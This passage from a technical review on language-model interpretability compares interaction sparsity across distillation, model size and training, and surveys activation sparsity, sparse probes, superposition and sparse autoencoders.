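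The Gini coefficient measures how sparse the interactions are. It is 0 if all interactions are equally strong and close to 1 if one among many accounts for all the strength. Distilled students had higher Gini coefficients than the original models, but students that went through ordinary fine-tuning did not become similarly sparse. This suggests that, with model size held constant, sparsity depends on the kind of training as well as its amount.

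This result does not necessarily conflict with the May study, in which fine-tuning first removed many interactions and later added more. Wang and colleagues trained their models for 10 or 20 passes and kept the version that did best on validation data, which may or may not have come from the early stage. They also used only AND interactions and scored the whole answer, while the May study used AND and OR interactions and scored the first token.

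Wang and colleagues then checked whether the students had learned the teacher's interactions. They took the strongest 10% in each model and counted how many were the same. Two random selections would overlap by 10% on average.

| Student | Teacher | Overlap before | Overlap after, across the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | GPT-2 1.5B | 19.8% | 23.1–27.0% |
| GPT-2 0.3B | GPT-2 1.5B | 23.0% | 25.7–31.6% |
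| GPT-2 0.7B | GPT-2 1.5B | 24.7% | 26.3–33.0% |
| OPT 1.3B | OPT 13B | 22.0% | 21.5–26.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | OPT 13B | 23.1% | 26.2–31.4% |
| OPT 6.7B | OPT 13B | 24.9% | 25.2–33.2% |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | 21.4% | 21.6–31.6% |

Distillation increased the overlap between the student's and teacher's strongest interactions in nearly every case. Overlap fell in five of 126 comparisons (using the strongest 5%, 10% or 15% of interactions), and four of those five involved a distillation method called ImitKD. About two thirds or more of the student's strongest 10% still differed from the teacher's. Either the students learned to give better answers while relying on largely different interactions, or the method used to identify interactions picks up many that matter little.

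Wang and colleagues also separated simple interactions, with up to four words, from complex ones with five or more. Sparsity increased mainly among the complex interactions, and students shared more of the simple interactions with their teachers. Moving the boundary to three or seven words gave the same pattern. So distillation made the students' interactions sparser mostly by suppressing complex ones, as the training hypothesis predicts.

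The drop in complex interactions is harder to interpret because the AND-only analysis turns OR relations, such as those among synonyms, into high-order effects. The drop could therefore partly reflect the student becoming less sensitive to synonyms. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the complex interactions that remained were important.

### Useful high-order interactions

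Student models that shared more of their teacher's complex interactions performed better. This overlap had an average correlation of 0.81 with answer quality, measured by how closely the wording matched reference answers, compared with 0.34 for simple interactions. These correlations are across distillation methods, and a better method could improve both overlap and answer quality without one causing the other.

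Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence by adding a penalty on complex interactions during distillation. A small penalty usually helped. On Dolly, for instance, it raised LLaMA-7B's answer-quality score from 28.48 to 29.00 with one method and from 26.26 to 27.80 with another. In tests on GPT-2 0.3B, increasing the penalty kept making the complex interactions sparser, but past a certain point the student shared fewer of them with the teacher and its answers got worse. Some complex interactions therefore seem to carry knowledge that the model needs. The answers could also have got worse because a large penalty competes with the main goal of imitating the teacher.

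We have good reason to expect some high-order interactions in language to be useful. In their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues give "raining cats and dogs", which has order 4, as an example of a meaningful interaction. A model can learn rare facts and exceptions, like mislabelled images, only through details that distinguish them from the common case, but the facts and exceptions are true. A high order may therefore indicate that a pattern is specific, which is a disadvantage only if the pattern never occurs again.

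The usual link with overfitting may also be weaker in pretraining. When a model sees a passage for the first time, its loss on that passage is effectively a test loss, so training and test loss should differ little. If the order of the model's interactions still rose, ordinary overfitting would be a poor explanation. The rise would more likely reflect genuine patterns that take longer to learn, in line with Marty and colleagues' theory that more data justifies more complex solutions. The fine-tuning and distillation studies cannot test this because both start from pretrained models and repeat a small dataset many times.

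Whether interactions cancel each other out and whether they recur across texts are probably better signs of overfitting than their order alone. An interaction among six words that raises the score in many unseen texts has generalised, but a pair of words that matters in only one training example has not.

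## Comparing language models of different sizes and generations

An interaction that several models rely on is less likely to be an accident of one model's training. In June 2026, Lou and colleagues used this idea to compare language models of different sizes and generations, applying the same interaction method to all of them. Their comparison is the broadest of its kind so far, but it mainly measures how similar the models' interactions are, rather than how few or how complex they are.

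### Sixteen models and ten words

The oldest models in the study are BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have roughly 350 million parameters each and learned to fill in missing words. The other fourteen predict the next word. They include Falcon-7B, three generations of LLaMA with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and six Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion. The study includes no closed models and none with more than about 14 billion parameters.

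The prompts are the beginnings of sentences, 20 from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. Lou and colleagues removed words with little meaning, such as articles and prepositions, and randomly selected ten of the remaining words in each prompt to keep the computation manageable. If a model split a word into several tokens, they masked all of them together, so every model had the same ten variables.

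Two models' interactions are comparable only if they explain the same prediction. For each pair of models, Lou and colleagues ranked all next tokens by probability in each model, added the two ranks, and chose the token with the lowest sum as the target. Suppose one model ranks "rates" first and "prices" second, while the other ranks "prices" first and "rates" fourth. The sums are 5 for "rates" and 3 for "prices", so the target is "prices". This rule finds a token that is fairly likely under both models, but the target for a given prompt can differ between pairs.

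### The formulas for cancellation and agreement

An interaction counts as shared if both models have it among their salient interactions and its effect has the same sign in both. For any group of interactions, Lou and colleagues measure cancellation as the fine-tuning study did, by the share of strength that remains:

ρ = |Σ *I*(*S*)| / Σ |*I*(*S*)|

The agreement score κ is the share of a model's prediction that comes from shared interactions:

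κ = average over prompts of |*v*<sub>shared</sub>| / (|*v*<sub>shared</sub>| + |*v*<sub>unshared</sub>|)

Here *v*<sub>shared</sub> is the sum of the model's shared effects and *v*<sub>unshared</sub> is the sum of its other effects. Lou and colleagues calculate κ for each model in a pair and average the two values.

For example, suppose a model has shared effects of 3 and 1, and unshared effects of 2, −1.5, 1 and −1. The shared effects add up to 4 and the unshared ones to 0.5, so κ is 4/4.5, or 89%. If we add absolute values instead, so that opposite signs don't cancel, the shared interactions account for 4 of 9.5, or 42%. If the effect of −1.5 were +1.5, the unshared effects would add up to 3.5 and κ would fall to 53%, even though the two models would still share the same interactions.

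A high κ can therefore mean that two models share a lot, or that their unshared effects largely cancel out. κ can also be well above zero when the models share few interactions. If all effects were independent random numbers of the same typical size, and 5 of a model's 80 interactions were shared, κ would average about 27%.

### Shared and unshared interactions

For each prediction, Lou and colleagues found 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared interactions were stronger on average and mostly raised the score of the target word. They also tended to be of lower order and cancelled each other less. Lou and colleagues interpret the unshared interactions as mostly noise or peculiarities of one model.

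The ends of the two ranges add up to the same total: 2 + 78 and 22 + 58 are both 80. Lou and colleagues describe a salience threshold without stating its value, but these numbers suggest that they kept the 80 strongest interactions of each model. If so, the models could not differ in their number of interactions, and the study says nothing about which of them is sparser. (The figure of 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, which they also give, is a general range from empirical studies.)

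A direct comparison of complexity is also missing. Lou and colleagues plot the strength of interactions at each order for some pairs of models, but they don't give an average order for each model or examine whether that average changes with model size.

The overlap ranges from roughly chance to well above it. Ten words allow 2,046 AND and OR interactions, so two random lists of 80 would share about three, one or two of them with the same sign. However, a small overlap does not prove that two models work differently, because different, equally sparse sets of interactions can explain the same scores. Some of the unshared interactions may therefore come from the search, and repeating it on each model would show how many.

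The lower order of shared interactions is also partly what one would expect by chance. Suppose two models each have 4 of the 10 possible single-word AND interactions and 20 of the 252 possible five-word ones. If these were random selections, the models would share about 1.6 of each kind on average, which is 40% of their single-word interactions but only 8% of their five-word ones.

The comparison of cancellation has a similar bias, because effects cancel less in small groups. If the effects had random signs and equal strengths, ρ would average about 0.38 for 5 effects and 0.10 for 70. But random signs would not explain why most of the shared effects raise the target word's score, so the shared interactions probably include genuine patterns.

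### Why newer models have more in common

On the financial texts, κ was between 61% and 77% for pairs of relatively advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B. It was lower for BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B. Results on the Wikipedia prompts were similar. Lou and colleagues suggest that training may lead advanced models towards a common set of patterns, though they call their evidence preliminary.

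This would fit the training hypothesis if better training removed accidental patterns, since those should differ between models. But agreement between models doesn't show that their interactions are sparse or simple. Two models could have a κ of 75% with five interactions each or with five hundred, and two identical networks would agree perfectly however complex their interactions were.

The comparison also cannot separate the effects of size and training. BERT-large has less than a twentieth of LLaMA3-8B's parameters, but it is also several years older and learned from much less text. Unlike LLaMA3-8B, it was not trained to predict the next word, which alone could make its interactions unusual.

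In the study, Falcon-7B agreed less with other models than LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B did, although it is almost as large and also predicts the next word. Parameter count can hardly explain this, so the cause is more likely to be data, training or architecture. On the Wikipedia prompts, however, Qwen2.5-1.5B had low agreement with other models and Qwen2.5-14B had high agreement. Since both belong to the same generation, this suggests that size matters too. Lou and colleagues tested only selected pairs of models, so neither comparison is conclusive.

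The newer models are not fully independent of each other either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B is a LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained further, so it may have kept some of LLaMA's interactions. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping web text. Since better models more often predict the correct word, two good models may rely on the same words simply because those words determine the answer.

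The study measured interactions among only ten selected words, so it could not detect any of order above ten. A longer pattern can also look simple because the other words stay unmasked. Lou and colleagues analysed only the next token, so the results may not hold for reasoning that develops over many sentences.

### Size and training within model families

Qin and colleagues studied how much interactions change when the formatting of a prompt changes, and they came closer to separating the effect of model size from that of training. Their 50 models include three sizes of Llama-2, each before and after chat training. Meta trained the three base models on the same amount of text, about 2 trillion tokens. Lower values of the study's measure mean that interactions changed less.

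| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.716 | 1.628 | 1.507 |
| After chat training | 1.691 | 1.541 | 1.433 |

Increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the value by 0.21 for the base models and 0.26 for the chat models, whereas chat training lowers it by only 0.03 to 0.09. Chat training is a small part of a model's training, though, so the table does not show how better pretraining would affect the value.

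The effect of size varied between model families. In the OLMo-2 series, the value fell from 1.739 at 1 billion parameters to 1.629 at 7 billion, but the 13- and 32-billion models were about as stable as the 7-billion one, at 1.631 and 1.623.

Newer generations of similar size were not always more stable either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 1.473, well below Llama-2-7B-Chat at 1.691. But among the instruction-tuned Qwen models, Qwen2-7B scored 1.368, Qwen2.5-7B 1.565 and Qwen3-8B 1.499. A later release date is therefore a poor measure of "better training", at least for this purpose.

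Qin and colleagues also divided the interactions by order. With ten words, for example, low-order interactions would have up to three words and high-order ones at least seven. Low-order interactions were already the most stable, and their stability also increased most with model size. High-order interactions remained very unstable even in large models. This is some evidence that extra parameters do not give a model dependable complex concepts. It does not show how many complex interactions large models have, because unstable interactions still count towards the total.

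The closest evidence on the number of interactions still comes from Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), who found that sparsity was relatively stable across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions through additional training but started from already trained models. Apparently nobody has yet measured the number and order of interactions across both model size and the stages of pretraining.

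### A crossed experiment with Pythia

The Pythia suite would make this possible because all of its models were trained on the same text in the same order. Researchers have already used it this way for other measures. *ExpertLens* (2025) compares the internal representations of models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters at seven points in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) finds that models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters tend to develop the tested abilities after similar numbers of tokens. Comparing different sizes at the same training step is therefore reasonable for at least some tasks.

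An experiment on interactions could use four model sizes (70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters) and four points in training (4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 steps). Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so these points come after roughly 8, 34, 134 and 300 billion tokens. The 410-million and 1.4-billion models both have 24 layers, but the larger one is twice as wide, so comparing them would mostly show the effect of width.

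The 1-billion-parameter model is best left out of this comparison. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) explains that this model was trained using a different number format from the others. It also has only 16 layers, fewer than the next smaller and next larger models.

All sixteen copies should receive the same prompts, with the same ten masked words, the same masking token and the same target word. The target should be the word that actually follows in the text, because choosing a new target for each pair of models would change the task. For each copy, researchers would then measure two things:

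- **Number:** the fewest interactions that reproduce the scores of all 1,024 masked versions to within a fixed percentage of the gap between the full and fully masked scores.
- **Order:** the average number of words per interaction, with stronger interactions counting more.

The hypotheses predict different results for the smallest and largest models early and late in training. The last column shows a third possibility, that longer training adds complex patterns whatever the model's size.

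| Model | Steps | Size hypothesis | Training hypothesis | Training adds complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4,000 | Low order | Many interactions | Low order |
| 70 million | 143,000 | Low order | Few interactions | High order |
| 12 billion | 4,000 | High order | Many interactions | Low order |
| 12 billion | 143,000 | High order | Few interactions | High order |

Some evidence supports the third possibility. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained transformers on natural language and made altered copies of the text that preserve interactions between tokens only up to a chosen order. The error for low-order interactions eventually stopped falling, while the models kept learning higher-order ones. However, these are interactions in the text, and a model's own interactions need not have the same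 order.

The result could also be mixed. If the order of interactions were high only in the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of training, complex concepts would seem to require both capacity and enough data. If the number of interactions fell during training while their order rose with model size, both original hypotheses would be partly right.

### Prompts, sample size and equal performance

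The choice of prompts matters because the models differ so much in ability. Biderman and colleagues tested them on Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage. After 93,000 training steps, the 70-million-parameter model was right 21% of the time and the 12-billion-parameter model 68%. Using only passages that every model gets right would select easy ones with obvious clues. But if researchers used all passages, the smallest model would often give the target word a low score for any version of the input, and more of its interactions would be noise. It would be best to report both sets of results.

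Twenty prompts would probably be too few. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, counts for OPT-1.3B had a standard deviation of about 52, which gives a standard error of about 12 with 20 prompts and 2.6 with 400. Using the same prompts for every model should also make differences easier to detect. With 400 prompts, the experiment would require about 6.6 million model runs on short texts. Lou and colleagues needed 30 to 60 seconds per prompt to search for the interactions, so searching 400 prompts for each of sixteen copies would take about 50 to 110 hours. Running each search twice to check whether the results are stable would double that time.

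The experiment should also include models with the same prediction error on new text, such as the fully trained 410-million-parameter model and an earlier checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter one. If the larger model still had higher-order interactions, size would matter beyond its effect on performance. Average benchmark accuracy would be too crude for matching the models. In *ExpertLens*, the 70-million and 1-billion-parameter models average 27% and 28% over eight benchmarks, although the larger one was right more than twice as often on Lambada.

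Pythia could also help show whether repeated text makes interactions more complex. With near-duplicates removed, the training text has about 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it start a second pass at around step 99,000. Models trained on the original text go through nearly all of it only once. If high-order interactions that cancel each other increased after that step only in the models trained on the deduplicated text, repetition would be the likely cause.

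None of this would fully test "more careful training", because the Pythia models differ far more in the amount of training than in its quality. Testing it would require new models, for example two with 410 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens, one on raw web text and the other on carefully filtered text.

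## Sparse neurons and sparse features inside larger models

Interactions between input words describe how a model's score depends on its input, whatever happens in between. Researchers can also look inside the model and ask how many of its parts respond to a piece of text. "Sparse" can then refer to three quantities:

- the share of neurons that are active on an input
- the number of neurons needed to read off one property, such as whether the text is in French
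- the number of features active at once, compared with the total number the model represents

A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that represents some property of the input. The share of neurons active at once, the number of neurons needed to recognise a property, and the share of features present at once can differ widely in the same model. For example, a layer of 10,000 neurons might have 500 (5%) active on each word. One neuron might be enough to recognise French, while the layer might represent 50,000 features, of which 50 (0.1%) are present on each word.

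### Active neurons in language and vision models

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and feed-forward blocks, which process each word's representation separately. The neurons in these studies belong to the feed-forward blocks. In the older design, neuron *i* computes

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, *k*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x*)

where *x* is the list of numbers that represents the current word and *k*<sub>*i*</sub> is a learned list of weights. The function max(0, *z*) is ReLU. It turns every negative value into exactly zero, which makes active neurons easy to count.

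In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the active neurons in T5, a language model, and ViT, a transformer that classifies images. Before training, about half of the neurons are active on any input, because random weights give positive and negative sums equally often. After training, an average of 3.0% were active in T5-Base and 6.3% in ViT-B/16. Both models have 3,072 neurons per block, so about 92 and 194 neurons per block were active, respectively.

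This is a rare comparison of a language model and an image classifier that uses the same measure and block width for both. The language model, T5-Base, is sparser, but it also has twice as many blocks, and the data and tasks differ. Sparse activation is not unique to language models or transformers, since Li and colleagues also found it in two-layer perceptrons.

The active neurons change from word to word. In the first block of a trained T5-Base, about 93.5% of neurons were active on less than 10% of the words, and none was permanently off.

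Li and colleagues also varied T5's size. Deeper models had a smaller share of active neurons, and many middle layers of a 32-layer model were below 1%. When they widened the blocks and changed nothing else, the share fell but the number of active neurons rose, so the wider model was sparser only as a proportion of its neurons.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the sparsity comes from meaningful patterns in the data. Giving random labels to up to 70% of the training images made ViT's neurons even sparser. With entirely random labels, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser, but fewer than 10% of neurons were active in every layer. Sparsity also appeared when the images were random pixels, and when the network never saw the same random example twice. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity. They show that the first training steps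 push activations down in a simplified network.

A network can therefore have few active neurons without having learned anything that applies to new data. Word interactions, by contrast, carried over less well between inputs when Li and Zhang trained networks on random labels.

### The activation function matters more than size

Most current language models use a different kind of block. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted gated design is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. In a gated block, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, after passing one of them through an activation function. SwiGLU uses SiLU:

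SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

For *z* = −1, this gives about −0.27, whereas ReLU gives 0. Hardly any neuron's output is exactly zero, so researchers need a rule for which outputs are too weak to count.

Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, based their rule on how much a neuron contributes. Let *n*<sub>*i*</sub> be the vector that neuron *i* adds to the block's output, and let *W* be the set of neurons whose vectors are shorter than some threshold. Leaving these neurons out causes a relative error of

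‖Σ *n*<sub>*i*</sub> over *W*‖ / ‖Σ *n*<sub>*i*</sub> over all neurons‖

Luo and colleagues remove neurons while allowing every layer the same error, and they raise that error until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 1% higher. They count the remaining neurons as active.

They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, once with ReLU and once with SiLU at each size, and measured the active share *A* as training went on. With *D* as the number of training tokens in billions, these curves fit the results:

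- ReLU: *A* = *A*<sub>0</sub> + exp(*b* − *cD*<sup>α</sup>)
- SiLU: *A* = *A*<sub>0</sub> − *c*/*D*<sup>α</sup>

Since *c* and α are positive, the share falls towards the limit *A*<sub>0</sub> in ReLU models and rises towards it in SiLU models. In the 0.8-billion-parameter models, the fitted share falls from 10.0% to 8.5% with ReLU and rises from 32.6% to 37.7% with SiLU as the data increases from 10 to 100 billion tokens. The limits for all sizes are as follows.

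| Parameters | Limit with ReLU | Limit with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 38.2% |
| 2.4 billion | 6.5% | – |

The choice of activation function changes the limit by more than 30 percentage points, while a twelvefold increase in model size changes it by less than 3. Yet the ReLU and SiLU models performed about equally well. At 1.2 billion parameters, for example, the ReLU model averaged 60.0% on commonsense questions and the SiLU model 59.6%.

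More data made one kind of model sparser and the other denser, although both were learning to predict the same text about equally well. This is a problem for the training hypothesis if it predicts that neurons become sparser. The share of active neurons seems to depend mainly on how a model encodes its computations, and is a poor measure of how many concepts the model uses.

The limits are extrapolations, and smaller models approached theirs with less data per parameter, so comparing models in the middle of training could show an effect of size that later disappears. Among ReLU models of the same size (0.1 billion parameters), deeper, narrower ones had fewer active neurons, up to a point. Luo and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth nearly constant when they compared sizes, while Li and colleagues varied width and depth separately, which may partly explain why Li and colleagues found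 a stronger effect.

Other studies also show that activation sparsity is easy to change. *ProSparse* (2024) replaced the activation function of trained LLaMA2 models with ReLU and gradually added a penalty on activity. It reports that 89.3% of activations were then zero in the 7-billion-parameter model and 88.8% in the 13-billion one, with performance comparable to the originals. *BitSparse* (2026) reports 82% sparsity for a 162-million-parameter model and 92.7% for an 8-billion one, but the larger model has a different architecture, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

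Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained gated ReLU models from scratch with a penalty on the average size of the activations. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons per block. On average, 911 were active without the penalty and fewer than 30 with a mild one. Average accuracy on seven tasks hardly changed, falling from 46.4% to 46.2%.

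With the same penalty setting, the average number of active neurons fell from 39 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 24 in a 2-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues found the opposite in wider T5 models. The penalty probably wasn't stronger on the larger model, because it is averaged over all neurons and layers, so each neuron is penalized less when there are more of them. The larger model was also trained on more data, 40 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, so either size or data could explain the drop.

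The number of active neurons varies widely around the average, depending on the word. Cetin and colleagues found the fewest active neurons on tokens that make the next token easy to predict, such as "doesn" and pieces of common web addresses. Words that carry more information, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most neurons. Even under a penalty so strong that fewer than one neuron was active on average, a few tokens activated several hundred.

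### How much inactivity a finished model tolerates

Researchers can set the weak activations in an existing model to zero and see when performance drops. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest activations that together made up a fraction *p* of the total and set the rest to zero. If five activations have strengths of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and *p* is 0.8, the first two are kept and the other three are set to zero, so the sparsity is 60%. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

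In the Gemma3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size. Training also plays a part, since larger instruction-tuned Gemma models tolerated more sparsity than base models of the same size. The training objective may matter as well. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words over several rounds, tolerated more sparsity than LLaMA3-8B, which has the same architecture.

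These results don't contradict those of Luo and colleagues, because Luo and colleagues allowed a small loss in predicting ordinary text, while Szatkowski and colleagues allowed a small loss on tasks such as multiple-choice questions. The models generally tolerated more sparsity on tasks that were easier for them. Most tasks are easier for larger models, which may explain part of the trend, since a model that chooses the right answer by a wide margin can lose much of its internal detail before it chooses a wrong one.

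### Reading one property from a few neurons

Even if many neurons are active, one of them might be enough to detect a given property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested this with sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, and a *k*-sparse probe uses at most *k* neurons. The fewer neurons a probe needs to predict a property well, the more sparsely the model represents that property.

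They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and varied *k* from 256 down to 1. They scored each probe by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it detects. A probe with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72.

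On average, larger models represented properties more sparsely. The models learned from the same text, so this is better evidence for an effect of size than most comparisons offer. It points away from the idea that more parameters make everything more tangled. But the average combines several patterns:

| Property | Change with model size |
|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons needed |
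| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change |
| Some of the simplest text properties | Fewest neurons needed in the smallest models |

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models can learn rarer properties and dedicate neurons to them, which would explain the results for facts. They can also split a broad property into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in online posts. A probe for "capital letters" then needs several neurons instead of one, so the larger model appears less sparse because it makes finer distinctions.

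Even when a single neuron detects a feature, the model may not rely much on that neuron to process it. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded almost only to French text, and fixed one at zero in models of different sizes. The error on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons in its feedforward layers, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one, so each neuron accounts for a much smaller share of its computation.

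A probe that needs several neurons to detect a property is also hard to interpret. The model might spread the property over neurons that respond to many unrelated things, or the property might combine simpler ones. For example, a probe for living female footballers could need three neurons, one for people who are alive, one for women and one for football, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

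### Superposition

Neurons that respond to many unrelated things are likely a result of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in the phrase "social security", which means something different from its two words. Three neurons in an early layer of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model responded to the phrase. Each also responded to many other phrases, but these were mostly different for each neuron. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" from other text almost perfectly.

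The smallest example has two neurons and three features. It can be drawn on a sheet of paper, with each axis showing the activation of one neuron. Three arrows start from the same point, 120 degrees apart, and each represents a feature. Projecting the current activations onto an arrow gives a reading of how strongly its feature is present.

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
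|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, removing the negative readings leaves the right answer. With two, the readings are weaker but still identify the correct pair. With all three, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. Superposition can therefore store many features in a small space only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time.

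Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) linked superposition to model size in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a small artificial network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. When superposition was strong, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width, for many different assumptions about how common each feature is. This happens because the squared overlap between two random directions also shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. They found a similar relation between width and error in several families of language models.

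If their explanation is right, a wider model could predict better because the features it already has interfere with each other less, even if it represents nothing more complex. The size hypothesis leaves out this possibility. Size could also partly explain the "clearer" concepts that the training hypothesis attributes to careful training. But the artificial network receives a fixed list of features, so experiments on it cannot show whether larger language models also learn new ones.

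### Sparse autoencoders and the size of the dictionary

If features overlap, looking at individual neurons will not reveal them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover them by rewriting a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given activations *x*, it computes

*z* = ReLU(*E*ᵀ*x* + *b*)  and  *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

where each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, each column of *D* is that feature's direction, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. A common training objective is to minimise

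‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*<sub>*i*</sub>|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a larger error. Another version has no penalty and keeps only the *K* largest entries of *z*.

Either way, researchers decide how sparse the result will be. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features in the dictionary and *K* set to 64. Only 0.4% of the features could be active at once, regardless of model size. The count of 64 active features doesn't measure how many concepts each model uses.

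The reconstruction error is more informative because it shows what the chosen number of features leaves out. Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this error falls predictably as the dictionary grows. When they kept the number of active features constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, which suggests that larger models represent more features. Their largest dictionary, for GPT-4, had 16 million features and was still far from complete. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

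The result can depend on how one measures the error. Koromilas and colleagues also replaced activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. Standard autoencoders that keep the *K* largest entries scored 0.971 out of 1 for both the 410-million and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the same dictionary size and 64 active features for each. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the autoencoders read from different layers.

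*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. For each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. However, about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

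The number of features also depends on how finely a dictionary divides concepts. A feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, even though the language model was the same. Researchers therefore can't compare the total number of features in two models unless they first agree on the level of detail.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that larger autoencoders reconstruct activations poorly on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones. Some of the reconstruction error may therefore come from structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express.

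### A control with random networks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse dictionary reveals what a model has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. Then they had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted when the feature would be active. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores and reconstruction errors.

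A random transformer has learned no concepts, yet dictionary learning still finds features in it that people can describe. A sparse, understandable dictionary therefore does not by itself show that the model's concepts are sparse.

One reply is that a network with random weights still receives real text. Each position holds one word out of tens of thousands, which is a very sparse signal, and random layers preserve much of it. An autoencoder can recover that signal and produce features such as "the word *bank*". These features are real, but they come from the text rather than from the network's training.

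Trained models should also have features that models with random weights lack. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract a feature is, since features in random networks tend to respond to particular words. For instance, random weights would be unlikely to produce a feature that responds to the same idea in several languages.

Researchers can also test a feature by adding its direction to a model's activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. A random network has no sensible output to change, so this test separates learned features from those that only reflect structure in the input. But researchers usually test only some features, which cannot show that a whole dictionary of millions of features describes the model correctly.

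Neuron counts do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones: about half of the neurons are active in an untrained ReLU network, and only a few per cent after training. But networks trained on random labels also become sparse, so the counts don't distinguish them from networks that have learned something useful.

### Features that do not simply add up

A standard autoencoder assumes that features combine by addition. Koromilas and colleagues question this assumption with the example of "Starbucks". A model may have features for stars and for coffee, but adding them represents stars and coffee, not the company. A standard autoencoder therefore needs a separate feature to represent the company.

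Their alternative, PolySAE, leaves the encoder unchanged and adds products of features to the reconstruction:

*x̂* = *c* + *y*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub>*y*<sub>3</sub>

Here *y*<sub>1</sub> is the usual sum, *y*<sub>2</sub> contains products of two features, and *y*<sub>3</sub> contains products of three. The product of "star" and "coffee" is zero unless both are active, like an AND interaction between words. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million possible pairs, too many to learn separately, so PolySAE first compresses the features into a small number of shared components and then multiplies those.

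Reconstruction errors were about the same as with standard autoencoders, but single features were better at identifying properties such as the topic of a news story, with average F1 scores about 8 points higher. The strength of a learned pair was almost unrelated to how often its two features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so the products do not merely reflect common combinations.

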